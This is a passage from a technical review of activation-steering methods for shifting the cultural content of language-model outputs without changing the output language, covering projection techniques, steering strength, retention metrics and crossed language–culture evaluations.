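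Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, applied PCA to parallel translations in two small language models. Code-switching means changing language partway through a text. They pooled the activations of all tokens in both languages, subtracted the overall average h̄, and took the first principal component u as the language direction. During generation, they changed each activation in the last two layers to

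h′ = h + s[(h − h̄) · u]u

If s = −1, this is a projection that leaves the activation at the average of the two languages along u. But the best values of s were almost all between −2.2 and −5, where the method reverses the language more than it removes it. At −3.5, for example, an activation 1 unit to the Spanish side of the average ends up 2.5 units to the English side.

They tested it on English talks whose second half had been translated into another language. In Llama 3.2 1B, an index of code-switching in the continuation fell from 0.64 to 0.03 for Chinese and from 0.62 to between 0.11 and 0.23 for Spanish, compared with 0.02 for purely English input. Small changes in s could make the model repeat itself. The tests didn't measure whether the meaning was preserved.

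The results for Hindi show a weakness of PCA. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the best s was +5, which strengthens the supposed language component instead of reversing it. Goncharov and colleagues think the greatest variation there came from something other than language. PCA isn't given the language of each token, and individual tokens differ in many ways. Comparing the average activation for each language, as Xie and colleagues do, largely avoids this problem.

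### Training language classifiers repeatedly

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) uses language labels to train a linear classifier that identifies the language from an activation. It then projects out the directions the classifier uses and trains a new classifier on what remains. After several rounds, a new linear classifier should do no better than chance. Applying the combined projection P to the culture direction v gives the cleaned direction v′ = Pv.

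Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, ran 20 rounds of INLP on tokens from talks in 15 languages. They then compared mBERT's predictions for tokens in English sentences before and after the projection. The English share of the 50 most likely words fell from 77 to 33 per cent, while the average similarity in meaning between the original word and the ten most likely predictions fell only slightly, from 0.471 to 0.438. For "mother", the predictions after projection included the Dutch *moeder* and the Russian *мать*. The top prediction was still English 87 per cent of the time, so INLP changed the language of the lower-ranked predictions far more than that of the top one.

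INLP can remove cultural content along with language identity, because its classifiers use anything that helps them tell languages apart. If the Turkish sentences mention Istanbul more often than the English ones, a direction for Istanbul helps to identify Turkish, and INLP will remove it. Something like this may have happened in mBERT. Gonen and colleagues found that the language subspace in the last layer separated text from Taiwan and mainland China, although the subspace for the word embeddings didn't. They suggest that differences in topic or grammar might explain this. The two sets of text also use different characters, which could account for some of the separation.

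INLP can also remove a large part of the activation space. If each round removes one direction per language, 20 rounds with 15 languages remove up to 300 of mBERT's 768 dimensions. If all 300 are removed, even a culture direction unrelated to language would lose about 39 per cent of its squared length on average. INLP is therefore a poor first choice for removing language identity from a culture direction, unless the texts are parallel and a few rounds are enough.

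### Cleaning the direction or every activation

The early studies removed language from every embedding, since they only wanted to compare meanings. Steering leaves a choice. A researcher can clean the culture direction once and then add it as usual,

h′ = h + αv′

or remove the language from every activation while the model generates text,

h′ = h − VVᵀh

Adding the cleaned direction v′ to an activation does not change the activation's position in the language subspace at that layer, because v′ has no component in that subspace. The activation therefore still contains the information that the model is writing Turkish. Removing the language from every activation sets that position to zero, which erases this information.

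Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, show what happens in the second case. To improve reasoning in languages other than English, they found a language subspace in ten models, using the same decomposition as Xie and colleagues. The more of it they removed, the more often Qwen 2.5 7B answered non-English questions in English. They therefore removed it in the middle layers and put it back in the upper ones. In all ten models, average accuracy on maths problems in 11 languages then rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points, and the share of answers in the question's language hardly fell.

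Removing language from mBERT made its predictions more multilingual, but removing it from Qwen made the answers more English. After the projection, Qwen's activations for other languages moved towards the English ones, which barely changed. This suggests that the English activations were already close to zero in the language subspace, so setting the others to zero there made them look English. Subtracting the average over all languages first, as Goncharov and colleagues do, would leave them at that average instead. This choice doesn't matter when cleaning a culture direction, because a direction is a difference and any constant cancels.

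Removing the language from every activation has another drawback for cultural questions, because the language is the only cue to the country in an implicit prompt. Zhao and colleagues didn't test cultural questions, but Han and colleagues' English vector had a small effect of this kind.

Putting the language back at the same layer makes the two approaches identical. Suppose one adds the uncleaned direction v, removes everything in the language subspace, and then restores the language part of the original activation. The result is

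(h + αv) − VVᵀ(h + αv) + VVᵀh = h + αv′

which is what adding the cleaned direction gives. Cleaning the direction once is therefore the simpler choice if the aim is to change the culture and leave the language alone.

### Choosing a strength for the cleaned direction

Projection shortens a direction, which complicates any comparison with the original. At α = 1, the uncleaned contrast in the example moves an activation by 3.69, and the cleaned one by only 0.8. If the cleaned direction produced fewer Turkish answers, the smaller shift alone could explain it.

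Multiplying the cleaned direction by 3.69/0.8, or about 4.6, makes the two lengths equal. The comparison then shows which direction changes the culture more for the same total disturbance to the activation. But the rescaled direction also moves the second coordinate, which contains only culture, 4.6 times as far as the uncleaned contrast does. Keeping α the same would instead show what the removed part contributed.

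A third option is to rescale the cleaned direction to make up only for the culture that projection removed. The culture difference c has length 1, but adding the cleaned direction moves an activation only 0.64 along c. Multiplying the cleaned direction by 1/(1 − cos²θ), or 1.56 here, restores the full movement. In practice θ is unknown, so a fair test should try a range of strengths for both directions. It should compare their effects at equal lengths and at each direction's best setting.

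*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies the equal-length approach to a different problem. It takes the direction for a type of figurative language in one language, projects out the average of the directions for the same type in other languages, and scales the remainder back to a length of 1. The original and modified directions then steer at the same strength, so a shorter vector can't explain differences in how well they work. In all 24 averages over models and languages, the comparison linked the removed component to how well steering worked. However, this method removes the component the languages share, whereas cleaning a culture direction should remove what differs between them.

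Rescaling also amplifies noise. Errors in an estimated direction are spread over thousands of dimensions, so projecting out a few dimensions leaves nearly all the error. If the contrast in the example also had a random error of length 0.4, that error would be about a tenth as long as the uncleaned vector but half as long as the remaining culture part. Multiplying by 4.6 would increase the error's length to about 1.8, and steering would add it to the activations. A cleaned direction estimated from too few texts may therefore steer badly even if the projection worked.

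### A covariance-adjusted projection

The 36 per cent loss assumes that ordinary angles are the right way to measure overlap. They may not be, because some coordinates vary much more than others or rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to language or culture. A covariance-adjusted inner product corrects for this:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

Here Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Two directions count as perpendicular if ⟨a, b⟩ = 0. Replacing the ordinary products in the projection formula gives

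v′ = v − (⟨u, v⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩)u

This can change the result considerably. Suppose the two coordinates in the example vary equally and have a correlation of 0.75. Up to a constant factor, the inner product is then a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 0.75(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁). The inner product of the language axis (1, 0) with the culture difference (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the two are now perpendicular. The inner product of the language axis with the contrast is 3.6 − 0.6 = 3, and the projection leaves the whole culture difference, (0.6, 0.8).

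It works this well only because the invented correlation happens to match the overlap. With no correlation, the result is (0, 0.8) again, and with a correlation of −0.75 it is (−0.6, 0.8), which is worse. A direction of (0.6, 0.8) also still moves the activation by 0.6 along the original language axis. If later layers use that axis to choose the output language, keeping the whole culture difference pushes the output somewhat towards Turkish.

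Marinov, Sharma and colleagues used this inner product to study how separate languages are from one another (*When Language Representations Interact*, June 2026). They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight Germanic and Romance languages, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the unembedding vectors of words and their translations. The model uses unembedding vectors to score possible next tokens, and Σ here is the covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary.

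The paper reports that the adjusted inner product reduces the overlap between language directions. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, but the paper notes that this can happen by chance in a space with so many dimensions. The exceptions are therefore more informative. The remaining overlap followed known similarities between languages. Directions involving German also overlapped with one for capitalisation, presumably because German capitalises all nouns. This suggests that a language direction can also capture features that merely correlate with the language.

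When Marinov and colleagues added language directions to the model's internal representations, the odds of words in the target language rose steadily as the directions were added more strongly. They still had limited control over generated text, which they attribute to tokenization and to the way each generated token affects the next. However, they took the directions from single words and tried only a limited range of strengths. Sterz and colleagues controlled the output language well by taking vectors from whole sentences and adding them at every layer. The weak control may therefore result more from how Marinov and colleagues intervened than from a general limit of language directions.

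The study doesn't include a culture direction, so it can't show that the adjusted projection would preserve more cultural content. Its covariance Σ also describes the vocabulary at the model's output. For a culture direction in a middle layer, one would have to estimate Σ from that layer's activations, which requires many texts and a choice of languages and topics.

### What linear removal leaves behind

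All these methods remove differences along straight lines in activation space, but language identity can also be encoded non-linearly. Suppose that on some coordinate, half of the Turkish activations are −1 and half are +1, while all the English ones are 0. Both averages are 0, so centering changes nothing, and no linear classifier can reliably separate the languages with a single threshold. But squaring the coordinate gives 1 for Turkish and 0 for English. The feed-forward networks in later layers are non-linear, so they could use such a pattern.

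A cleaned culture direction can still affect the output language. Adding it leaves the linear language coordinates unchanged at one layer, but later layers may process the new activation in a way that makes Turkish words more likely. Removing language can also remove some cultural content, because some sparse features carry both.

Two studies offer evidence of non-linear structure, but neither establishes how much there is. Gonen and colleagues prompted mBERT to translate English words by completing sentences such as "The word 'dog' in French is", and its top answer was correct 44.9 per cent of the time. Subtracting the average English vector from a word's vector and adding the average vector for the other language gave the correct translation only 10.5 per cent of the time. They infer that the model stores most of its translation knowledge non-linearly. But prompting uses the whole network,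 while the arithmetic uses only the word vectors, so the gap may partly reflect how much computation each method allows.

Goncharov and colleagues also suggest that non-linear interactions explain why their method reduced the difference between the predictions for mixed and purely English text by at most 55 per cent. Here too, there may be simpler explanations, since the steered model still had half a sentence in another language in its context and the method changed only one direction in the last two layers.

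### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have projected language identity out of a culture direction and then measured both the cultural content and the language of the answers. Zhao and colleagues removed language identity and recorded the output language, but they tested reasoning. Han and colleagues measured the angle between a language vector and a culture vector but did not remove either from the other. Al Ghussin and colleagues added language vectors to models answering cultural questions and left a comparison with culture-specific directions to future work. Their language vectors were stable with far fewer than 1,000 sentences, so estimating language identity should not be an obstacle to the experiment.

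Han and colleagues measured angles between the English and local vectors that approach 90 degrees in the deeper layers. At 80 degrees, projecting out the English vector would remove only 3 per cent of the local vector's squared length, compared with 25 per cent at 60 degrees. Projecting language identity out of a stated-country direction in those deeper layers would therefore probably change it little.

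Removing language identity could improve directions computed from translations more than stated-country directions. If a large language-identity component limited how strongly Veselovsky and colleagues could steer with their translation directions, removing it should allow stronger steering and bring the results closer to those of the stated-country directions. If the directions still steered poorly at every strength after the removal, the translations probably contained too little cultural signal.

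## How can culture be steered while the output stays in one language?

Projection removes the language difference from a direction that already contains one. The alternative is to use a single language from the start, in the texts that define the direction, the prompts and the answers. Veselovsky and colleagues did this for the texts by computing stated-country directions from English prompts alone. The answers need more care, because steering can change the output language even when the direction comes from contrasting texts in the same language.

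### English sentences about four African countries

Said and Shock used English at every stage of their steering experiment. They had 200 sentence pairs for each of four countries: Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. One Nigerian sentence describes Yoruba men displaying their wealth at a party by wearing an agbada, an embroidered three-piece robe. Its counterpart describes Western men wearing a tuxedo at a black-tie event. Both are about formal dress, so the topic mostly cancels out, although the words "Yoruba" and "Western" remain.

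They gave each sentence to Gemma 4 31B in chat format, with a request to complete it, and averaged the activations over all tokens. They scaled each country's difference in means to length 1 and added it at layer 24 of 60, at every token position, including the prompt's. They chose the layer in a pilot on Nigeria alone.

The test used 40 sentence openings that named none of the four countries, with five completions for each. One opening concerned the nickname of the national football team of "this country". Without steering, the model named Australia's Socceroos. At strength 50, the directions produced the Super Eagles for Nigeria, the Black Stars for Ghana, the Harambee Stars for Kenya and Bafana Bafana for South Africa. A random direction produced England's Three Lions.

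Said and Shock identified the country of each completion in two ways. They searched for words typical of a country, such as *suya* for Nigeria when the opening is about grilled meat, and they asked Gemini 3 Pro to name the country. The main hit rate counts a completion if either method assigns it to the intended country, and the stricter rate requires both. For comparison, they steered with five random directions of the same length.

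| Country | Best strength | Hit rate, either method | Hit rate, both methods | Random directions, either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 40 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| South Africa | 40 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Ghana | 50 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Kenya | 50 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

(Nigeria's stricter rate comes from a strength of 50.)

The directions clearly have an effect that random ones don't. How well they work is less certain, since the two rates for Ghana differ by 27 points. Even the stricter rate doesn't combine two independent judgments, because Gemini received the result of the word search before judging.

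Said and Shock also chose the best strengths using the same prompts they used to calculate the rates, which makes the rates look better than they would on new prompts. The effect is probably small, because at a common strength of 50 the rate for South Africa falls to 72 per cent and the rates for the other three countries change by at most one percentage point. The small number of prompts is a bigger problem. When Said and Shock resampled the prompts, the 95 per cent interval for Kenya ran from 53 to 79 per cent.

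The most frequent confusion was between Ghana and Nigeria. At a strength of 30, the Ghana direction produced Nigerian content in 39.1 per cent of completions and Ghanaian content in 38.6 per cent. At 50, it still produced Nigerian content in 15.0 per cent, and the Nigeria direction produced Ghanaian content in 10.5 per cent. Weak steering seems to be enough to make the content West African, but not to make it specifically Ghanaian. Some of these errors may come from the scoring, since people eat *suya* in both countries.

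The prompts make steering easier than it would be in ordinary use. An opening about "this country" has to be about some country, so steering only has to determine which one. A question about what to cook for a wedding can be answered without reference to any country, so weak steering might have no effect. Said and Shock also didn't compare steering with a prompt that names the country, so the hit rates don't show whether steering has any advantage over writing "in Ghana". They tested no prompts in Swahili, Hausa or any other African language.

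They also did not count how many completions stayed in English. Their automatic coherence check requires only five or more words and not too much repetition, so a Hausa sentence would pass, and the word search would find *suya* in any language. These measures would therefore not have detected switches from English to Hausa, though such switches were probably rare.

### One question with two answers

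Manev kept even more of the text constant by pairing two answers to the same English question. The goal was to make Gemma 3 12B answer in English the way it answers in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

Manev sampled many answers to each question and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the steered English answers and the model's answers in the other language. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answers. The next table gives the results on held-out questions for the version of the pairs that worked most consistently. The persona prompt told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person born and still living in the country.

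| Language | No intervention | Steering | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.524 | 0.436 | 0.396 |
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.490 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.411 |

Steering had much of the prompt's effect, although the Spanish improvement was not statistically significant. It also changed answers about facts that needed no correction. Steering with one Bulgarian direction made answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for 36, while the persona prompt hardly changed such answers.

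The difference was much larger on everyday customs. Manev wrote 50 scenarios per language with Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in English and each with two options. One offers a choice between dinner at about seven, as in English-speaking countries, and at about ten, as in Spain. The unsteered model chose the local option 32.7 per cent of the time, the steered model 33.3 per cent and the model with the persona prompt 86.0 per cent. Some of the prompt's success may reflect stereotypes, because Manev asked Gemini for highly typical situations and the persona prompt asks for a typical person.

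Manev concludes that the directions capture factual preferences but not a broader cultural perspective. This is plausible, since pairs about citizenship, occupations and religion contain little information about dinner times. Said and Shock's sentences describe customs directly, which may partly explain why their directions moved open-ended completions towards the intended country. A same-language contrast keeps language identity out of a direction, but the subject matter of the contrast still limits which cultural content the direction captures.

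### Tokens, layers and strength

The choice of token positions may also explain Manev's result. According to the method description, Manev added the direction only at positions generated after the prompt. But the whole answer to each scenario is one letter, which the model chooses from the activation at the last token of the prompt. If steering began only after that token, it came too late to affect the letter. Consistent with this, when the model always gave its most likely answer, steering changed the number of local choices by at most one in 50 for each language.

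But Manev also fine-tuned the model on the same kind of pairs, and the fine-tuned model did no better on the scenarios. Fine-tuning affects every position, so the narrow content of the pairs may be the whole explanation. Repeating the test while also adding the direction to the prompt tokens would distinguish the two explanations.

The token positions used to compute a direction seem to matter less than the format of the text. When Said and Shock took activations only from the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, the hit rates were within about 3 points of those from averaging over all tokens. When they used raw sentences instead, the rate fell from 89 to 49 per cent for Nigeria and from 71 to 16 per cent for Ghana. A direction probably works best when it is computed from texts in the same format as the prompts it will steer.

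There is no agreement on which layer to steer. Manev tried 15 strengths at each of the 48 layers, and the best settings ranged from layer 24 to 47 and from strength 2 to 30. That made 720 settings to choose from for each direction, while the test sets contained at most about 25 subjects per language. Much of the spread could therefore be due to chance.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, measures the size of an intervention relative to the original activation, which makes strengths from different studies easier to compare:

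ρ = |h′ − h| / |h|

In an invented example, adding a vector of length 40 to an activation of length 400 gives ρ = 0.1, a modest change. Adding the same vector to an activation of length 80 gives ρ = 0.5.

Comparisons between layers would also be fairer at equal ρ, since activations tend to grow with depth. When *CLaS-Bench* tested language vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, a strength of 1 was enough in the early layers, but a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20 of 32. Strong steering made the output incoherent when applied in an early layer, but not in later ones.

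Steering can be too strong even when the output is fluent. In Said and Shock's experiment, very strong steering produced less recognisable content from the intended country and from the other three, but nearly all the completions still passed the coherence check. Researchers therefore need to find the strength at which the cultural effect peaks, as well as the strength at which the text breaks down.

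### Counting the outputs that keep their language

Output-language retention is a simple fraction:

retention = number of outputs in the intended language / number of all outputs

A language-identification program usually does the counting. The unsteered model needs a retention figure too, since some models switch language without any steering.

The best worked example concerns slang. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for a representation of informality in Gemma 2 9B that doesn't depend on the language. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" for flames or for something excellent. In each language, they ranked sparse features by how much more often they were active on the slang uses than on the literal ones. They then averaged the vectors of the ten layer 20 features that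 ranked in the top 100 in all three languages, and used the result as the steering direction.

Each comparison stays within one language, and the intersection discards features that help in only one. One could build a culture direction the same way, by contrasting texts about Turkey and the United States within English, within Turkish and within German, then keeping only the shared features.

Kialy and colleagues steered completions of 20 sentence openings in nine languages, six of which they had not used to find the features. They varied the steering strength from −150, which should make the text formal, to 100, which should make it informal. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of the 1,080 completions. Formality fell as the strength rose in every language, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.51. Steering with random features had almost no effect in English and German, the only languages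 where the team tried it.

About 90 per cent of the completions stayed in the intended language. The share was above 95 per cent for Hebrew, Russian and Japanese and above 80 per cent for the other languages. Most switches were to English, and switches were more common when the direction made the text more informal.

Retention can be 90 per cent overall but much lower at the strength someone would actually use. The overall figure averages six strengths, including zero and the three formal ones, with 180 completions each, so about 108 completions switched language. If half of those switches happened at 100, the most informal strength, then 30 per cent of the completions at that strength were in the wrong language. A study should therefore report retention separately for each strength.

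Outputs that switch language can also inflate the measured steering effect. If the model completes a Thai sentence in casual English, the formality score counts this as successful steering in Thai. Similarly, an English answer about rakı to a Turkish question would count as successful cultural steering. Measuring the effect only on outputs that stayed in the original language, and reporting what share did, avoids this.

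The switches to English may come from the features themselves. Kialy and colleagues found that the words the features make more likely are mostly English, such as "dudes", "vibes" and "swag". This was true even of a feature that distinguished slang from literal use in Hebrew and Russian but not in English. A direction computed by contrasting only Hebrew texts can therefore still make English words more likely in the output.

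Retention alone is easy to achieve with useless text. A model that repeats one Turkish word forever has perfect retention in Turkish. *CLaS-Bench* therefore combines two measures. F is the share of outputs in the intended language, and R is the average relevance of the answers to the question, which another language model rates as 0, 1 or 2 and which is then divided by 2. The score is their harmonic mean:

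S = 2FR / (F + R)

S is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so it stays low unless both are high. If every output is in the right language but the average relevance is only 0.2, S is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6.

A weakness of the formula is that it averages each measure over all outputs before combining them. If half the outputs are irrelevant text in the right language and the other half are relevant answers in the wrong language, F, R and S are all 0.5, even though no output is usable. Counting only the outputs that are in the right language, relevant and culturally appropriate would be stricter and easier to interpret.

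Studies of cultural steering seldom report how often the output stays in the same language. Said and Shock give no figure, and neither do Veselovsky and colleagues, although their published examples stayed in English. Manev had a label for answers in the wrong language but doesn't give a rate for the steered outputs. Manev's main measure couldn't detect a language switch, because a language model converted every answer into English before the comparison.

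Han and colleagues, Dang and colleagues, and Dao-Sy and colleagues scored models' choices among fixed options, so the question of output language hardly arises in their main results. Khanuja and colleagues had longer texts rated for faithfulness, rarity and fluency, but none of those ratings measures how often the texts changed language. The slang figure is therefore the closest guide to how often steering will change the output language, and it comes from a single model.

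### Where the output language switches

If particular layers determine a model's output language, a researcher could try to steer culture at other layers. Srivastav looked for such language layers in two very small models, Qwen 3.5 2B with 24 layers and Llama 3.2 1B with 16. At each layer, Srivastav used PCA on sentences from United Nations documents to get 150 components, and chose the one that best separated the two languages as the language axis. Srivastav then added this axis one layer at a time and recorded the language of the output.

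The effective layers depended on the languages and the direction of the switch. In Qwen, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 and met strong resistance at layer 12, which did not occur when switching from Chinese to English. Switching from English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and again in layers 17 to 21, while Spanish to English worked best in layers 12 to 17. Llama could be switched in much earlier layers, including layers 4 to 6 for Chinese.

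Random vectors of the same length had little effect in Qwen. At layer 18, steering along the language axis raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for random vectors. In Llama's late layers, random vectors did shift the output language somewhat, so a small model's output language may be less stable under any kind of steering.

These results suggest that the risk differs between English and other output languages. Said and Shock steered at 40 per cent of the model's depth, Kialy and colleagues at 48 per cent, and Han and colleagues at 58 per cent. In Qwen, English output switched to Spanish most easily outside this range, at 21 to 29 per cent and 71 to 88 per cent of the depth. Spanish output switched to English most easily at 50 to 71 per cent, which overlaps with the range. A culture direction that still carries some language identity might therefore do little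 harm to English answers but turn Spanish ones into English. Because the comparison involves different models, it is only a reason to measure retention separately for each output language.

English also appeared when Srivastav removed the language axis instead of adding it. Removing it at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176 in Qwen and from 0.934 to 0.26 in Llama, and the models mostly wrote English instead. Removing it in Qwen's early or middle layers had no such effect.

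The last layer is a poor place to steer because both models tended to repeat themselves there, although the amount of repetition depends on the steering strength. At a strength of 0.5, steering Qwen's last layer produced 98 per cent Chinese characters with no more repetition than steering layer 17 at a strength of 3.

Srivastav argues that the axis changes the language and preserves the meaning. In one example, a steered model still refused a harmful request after switching from Spanish to English. In another, the meaning changed. Without steering, Qwen wrote in Chinese that Bob Dylan had received the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, but when steered towards English at layer 18, it wrote that he had never received it. Anyone who uses a language vector to control the output should therefore also check the content.

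### An instruction or a language vector

The simplest way to keep the output in one language is to add an instruction such as "Answer in English" to the prompt. *CLaS-Bench* compares such instructions with language vectors on 70 questions in 32 languages. This task is usually harder than keeping the output in the language of the question, since in 31 of 32 cases the model must switch to a different one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 84.5 per cent for difference-in-means vectors, 67.7 for an instruction in English and 67.3 for an instruction in the target language.

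The English instruction scored higher than the vectors in some languages. For answers in Swahili, the instruction scored 83.8 per cent and the vectors 49.8. For Georgian, the scores were 80.3 and 32.9. An instruction may therefore be the safer choice for languages with less training data.

English was the opposite case, with the vector scoring 95.9 per cent and the instruction only 7.1. A model that answered in English only when the question was already in English would have an F of 1/32 and an S of at most about 6 per cent, so the instruction evidently had almost no effect on questions in other languages. The score provides little information about its effect on English questions, which the model would normally answer in English anyway.

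Using a vector to hold a language requires a different calculation from using one to switch languages. The vectors in *CLaS-Bench* are the average for the target language minus the average for the source language, which is zero when the two are the same. The average for one language minus the average over many, as in Sterz and colleagues' method, would still work. If r is that vector and v the culture direction, adding both at the same layer gives

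h′ = h + αv + βr = h + α(v + (β/α)r)

This is the same as steering with a culture direction whose language part has been adjusted. The method resembles subtracting a language difference, except that the researcher sets the amount by watching the output language instead of estimating it from texts.

The source of r matters for the same reason as in projection. *CLaS-Bench* computes its vectors from ordinary web text, so its English vector probably contains American content. If so, adding it to keep a Turkish-themed answer in English would shift the content back towards American culture. Computing r from parallel text such as FLORES reduces this problem, and instructing the model to answer in English avoids the need for a vector.

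One could also add the language vector at a later layer than the culture direction, to correct the language after the culture direction has been applied. Han and colleagues' surgical steering uses two layers, but in the opposite order, and they tested it on multiple-choice questions. Their results therefore don't show whether a later language vector would keep free text in one language.

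## How can one tell a cultural shift from a linguistic one?

Even when a steered answer stays in English, the change may be only superficial. If a "Turkish" vector changes a character's name from Emma to Ayşe but leaves her eating pancakes with maple syrup, a score that counts names will still show a cultural shift. Researchers who compare models across languages have the same problem, and some of their checks also work for steering.

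### Crossing the language with the culture

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, varied the language of a question separately from the country it concerns. They started from BLEnD, the benchmark of everyday knowledge that Han and colleagues also used. A question about the most popular sports team can concern China or the United States, and a model can receive either version in Chinese or English. This is the same two-by-two design used for activations, but it compares the model's answers instead. The test pairs English with each of Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Persian and Sundanese, with 500 questions in every combination of language and country.

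Eight models giving short answers scored, on average, 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia when asked in Indonesian. On questions about Iran, they scored about 1 point lower in Persian than in English. The Indonesian result is the most surprising because these models are usually weaker in Indonesian. Llama 3 8B, for instance, scored 64.4 per cent in English and 52.4 per cent in Indonesian on the same exam questions.

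The questions name the country, so the models didn't need the language to identify it. The advantage is therefore in how well a model retrieves what it knows about a country, which is different from the explicit–implicit gap.

Comparing only two of the four combinations can mislead. When asked in Spanish, the eight models averaged 68.1 per cent on questions about Spain and 72.9 per cent on questions about the United States. They may know less about Spain, or the questions about Spain may be harder. Using all four combinations avoids this problem. For Turkey, the calculation would be

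[accuracy on Turkey in Turkish − accuracy on Turkey in English] − [accuracy on the US in Turkish − accuracy on the US in English]

Each bracket compares the same questions in two languages, so the difficulty of the questions cancels. Subtracting the second bracket removes the general effect of working in Turkish.

*The Masked Advantage* makes the same subtraction with culturally neutral questions in place of American ones. It measures differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a percentage point is a larger change in the odds near 0 or 100 per cent than near 50. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is 0.41 on this scale, and a rise from 90 to 94 per cent is 0.55. In Telugu and Nepali, the models were 1.22 worse than in English on neutral questions but only 0.27 worse on local ones. Subtracting the neutral gap gives the local languages an advantage of 0.95 on local questions, although the raw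 scores favoured English.

Translation could inflate this advantage. The local questions come from sources in the local language, and the neutral ones come from an exam set first written in English. If translation makes a question harder by t, it lowers the English scores on local questions and the local-language scores on neutral questions, which adds 2t to the measured advantage. The average advantage over the 13 languages is about 0.75, so a t of 0.375 would explain all of it. That is a drop of about 9 percentage points for a model that gets 60 per cent right. Native speakers checked the translations of the local questions, so a loss this large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the advantage.

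Ying and colleagues' results have a similar weakness. The accepted English answers about Indonesia are translations, so a model that correctly describes a dish in different words can be marked wrong.

### What the neurons add

Ying and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each question, they recorded the five most active neurons in every layer while the model wrote its answer. They then calculated what share of these neurons appeared when the question was in the local language but not when the same question was in English.

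Where the local language helped, this share was usually higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States, and where it didn't, the share was lower. Spanish was an exception. Ying and colleagues suggest that the additional neurons let the model draw on knowledge that it doesn't fully access when asked in English.

If a model answers "hot pot" in Chinese and "noodles" in English, the two answers will activate different neurons because they mean different things. Such disagreements are most common where accuracy depends on the language, so a simpler explanation could be that the additional neurons reflect the different answers without causing them. Comparing only questions with the same answer in both languages would help to rule out this explanation. Switching off the additional neurons would be a more direct test, but the study masked neurons only to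 choose the cut-off of five per layer.

The crossed design is easy to apply to a steering vector. If the vector improves Turkish-language answers about Turkey and the United States equally, it has probably improved the model's Turkish. If it improves answers about Turkey in both languages but doesn't change answers about the United States, the effect is cultural.

### Removing names and original wording

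Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, had 12 models write stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. A language model picked out "cultural markers", short phrases such as the name of a dish, festival, place or person, and rated each from 1 to 7 for its relevance to the English, French and Chinese contexts. In each language, for both stories and news, the average rating was highest for the context matching the text's language, by 2.4 to 4.8 points over the average of the other two.

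This looks like evidence that the models adapt their stories to a culture. But Feng and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess the original language from the markers alone, before and after removing some of the cues:

| Version of the marker | Correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1 |
| English translation | 72.1 |
| English translation with names masked | 55.8 |
| Chance | 33.3 |

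Translation and masking together reduced the classifier's lead over chance from 65.8 to 22.5 points, so about a third of it remained. The first figure is unsurprising, since Chinese characters alone identify Chinese.

That third is an imperfect measure of cultural content. Feng and colleagues translated single markers rather than whole stories, so the test excludes plots, manners and family roles. Masking can also remove real cultural content, such as the name of a festival. On the other hand, the English markers were originals while the French and Chinese ones were translations, and a classifier might detect the difference in style.

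The drop matters for any score that counts local names or dishes. Said and Shock's search for such words even counts matches inside longer words, so a Turkish word list that included *Ege*, the Turkish name for the Aegean, would find it in "college" and "vegetable". The search would be easy to fix, but a vector that only made Turkish vocabulary more likely would still raise the count and could also mislead a language model acting as judge.

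One remedy is to score each text twice, first as written and then with names masked and foreign words described in English. Suppose a judge places 70 per cent of the steered texts and 10 per cent of the unsteered ones in Turkey. If masking changes these figures to 25 and 8 per cent, the effect of steering falls from 60 points to 17. The remaining 17 points must come from something other than the masked words, such as what the characters do. But the masked score can be too strict, because describing rakı as an "aniseed spirit", which could also mean ouzo or arak, removes some of the evidence that a text is specifically Turkish.

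Masking can also miss cues. Feng and colleagues tried to hide the gender of each story's main character by deleting names and words like "she". In English, a classifier's score for detecting gender fell from 0.999 to 0.634, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In French, the score barely moved, from 0.998 to 0.994, because French grammar still marked the gender. Training a classifier on the masked texts is therefore a useful way to check whether the masking worked.

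### Comparing a probe with word counts

Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations. If the probe can distinguish cultural questions from neutral ones, they may conclude that the model represents the difference. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this conclusion needs a baseline.

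Researchers sorted 125 questions from GeoMLAMA, a benchmark of regional facts, by whether the correct answer changes with the language. For English and Chinese, it changes for 100 questions and stays the same for 25. A probe on the activations could separate the two groups. But so could a probe on TF–IDF scores, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts, and a probe on standard word vectors, which contain nothing from the models under test.

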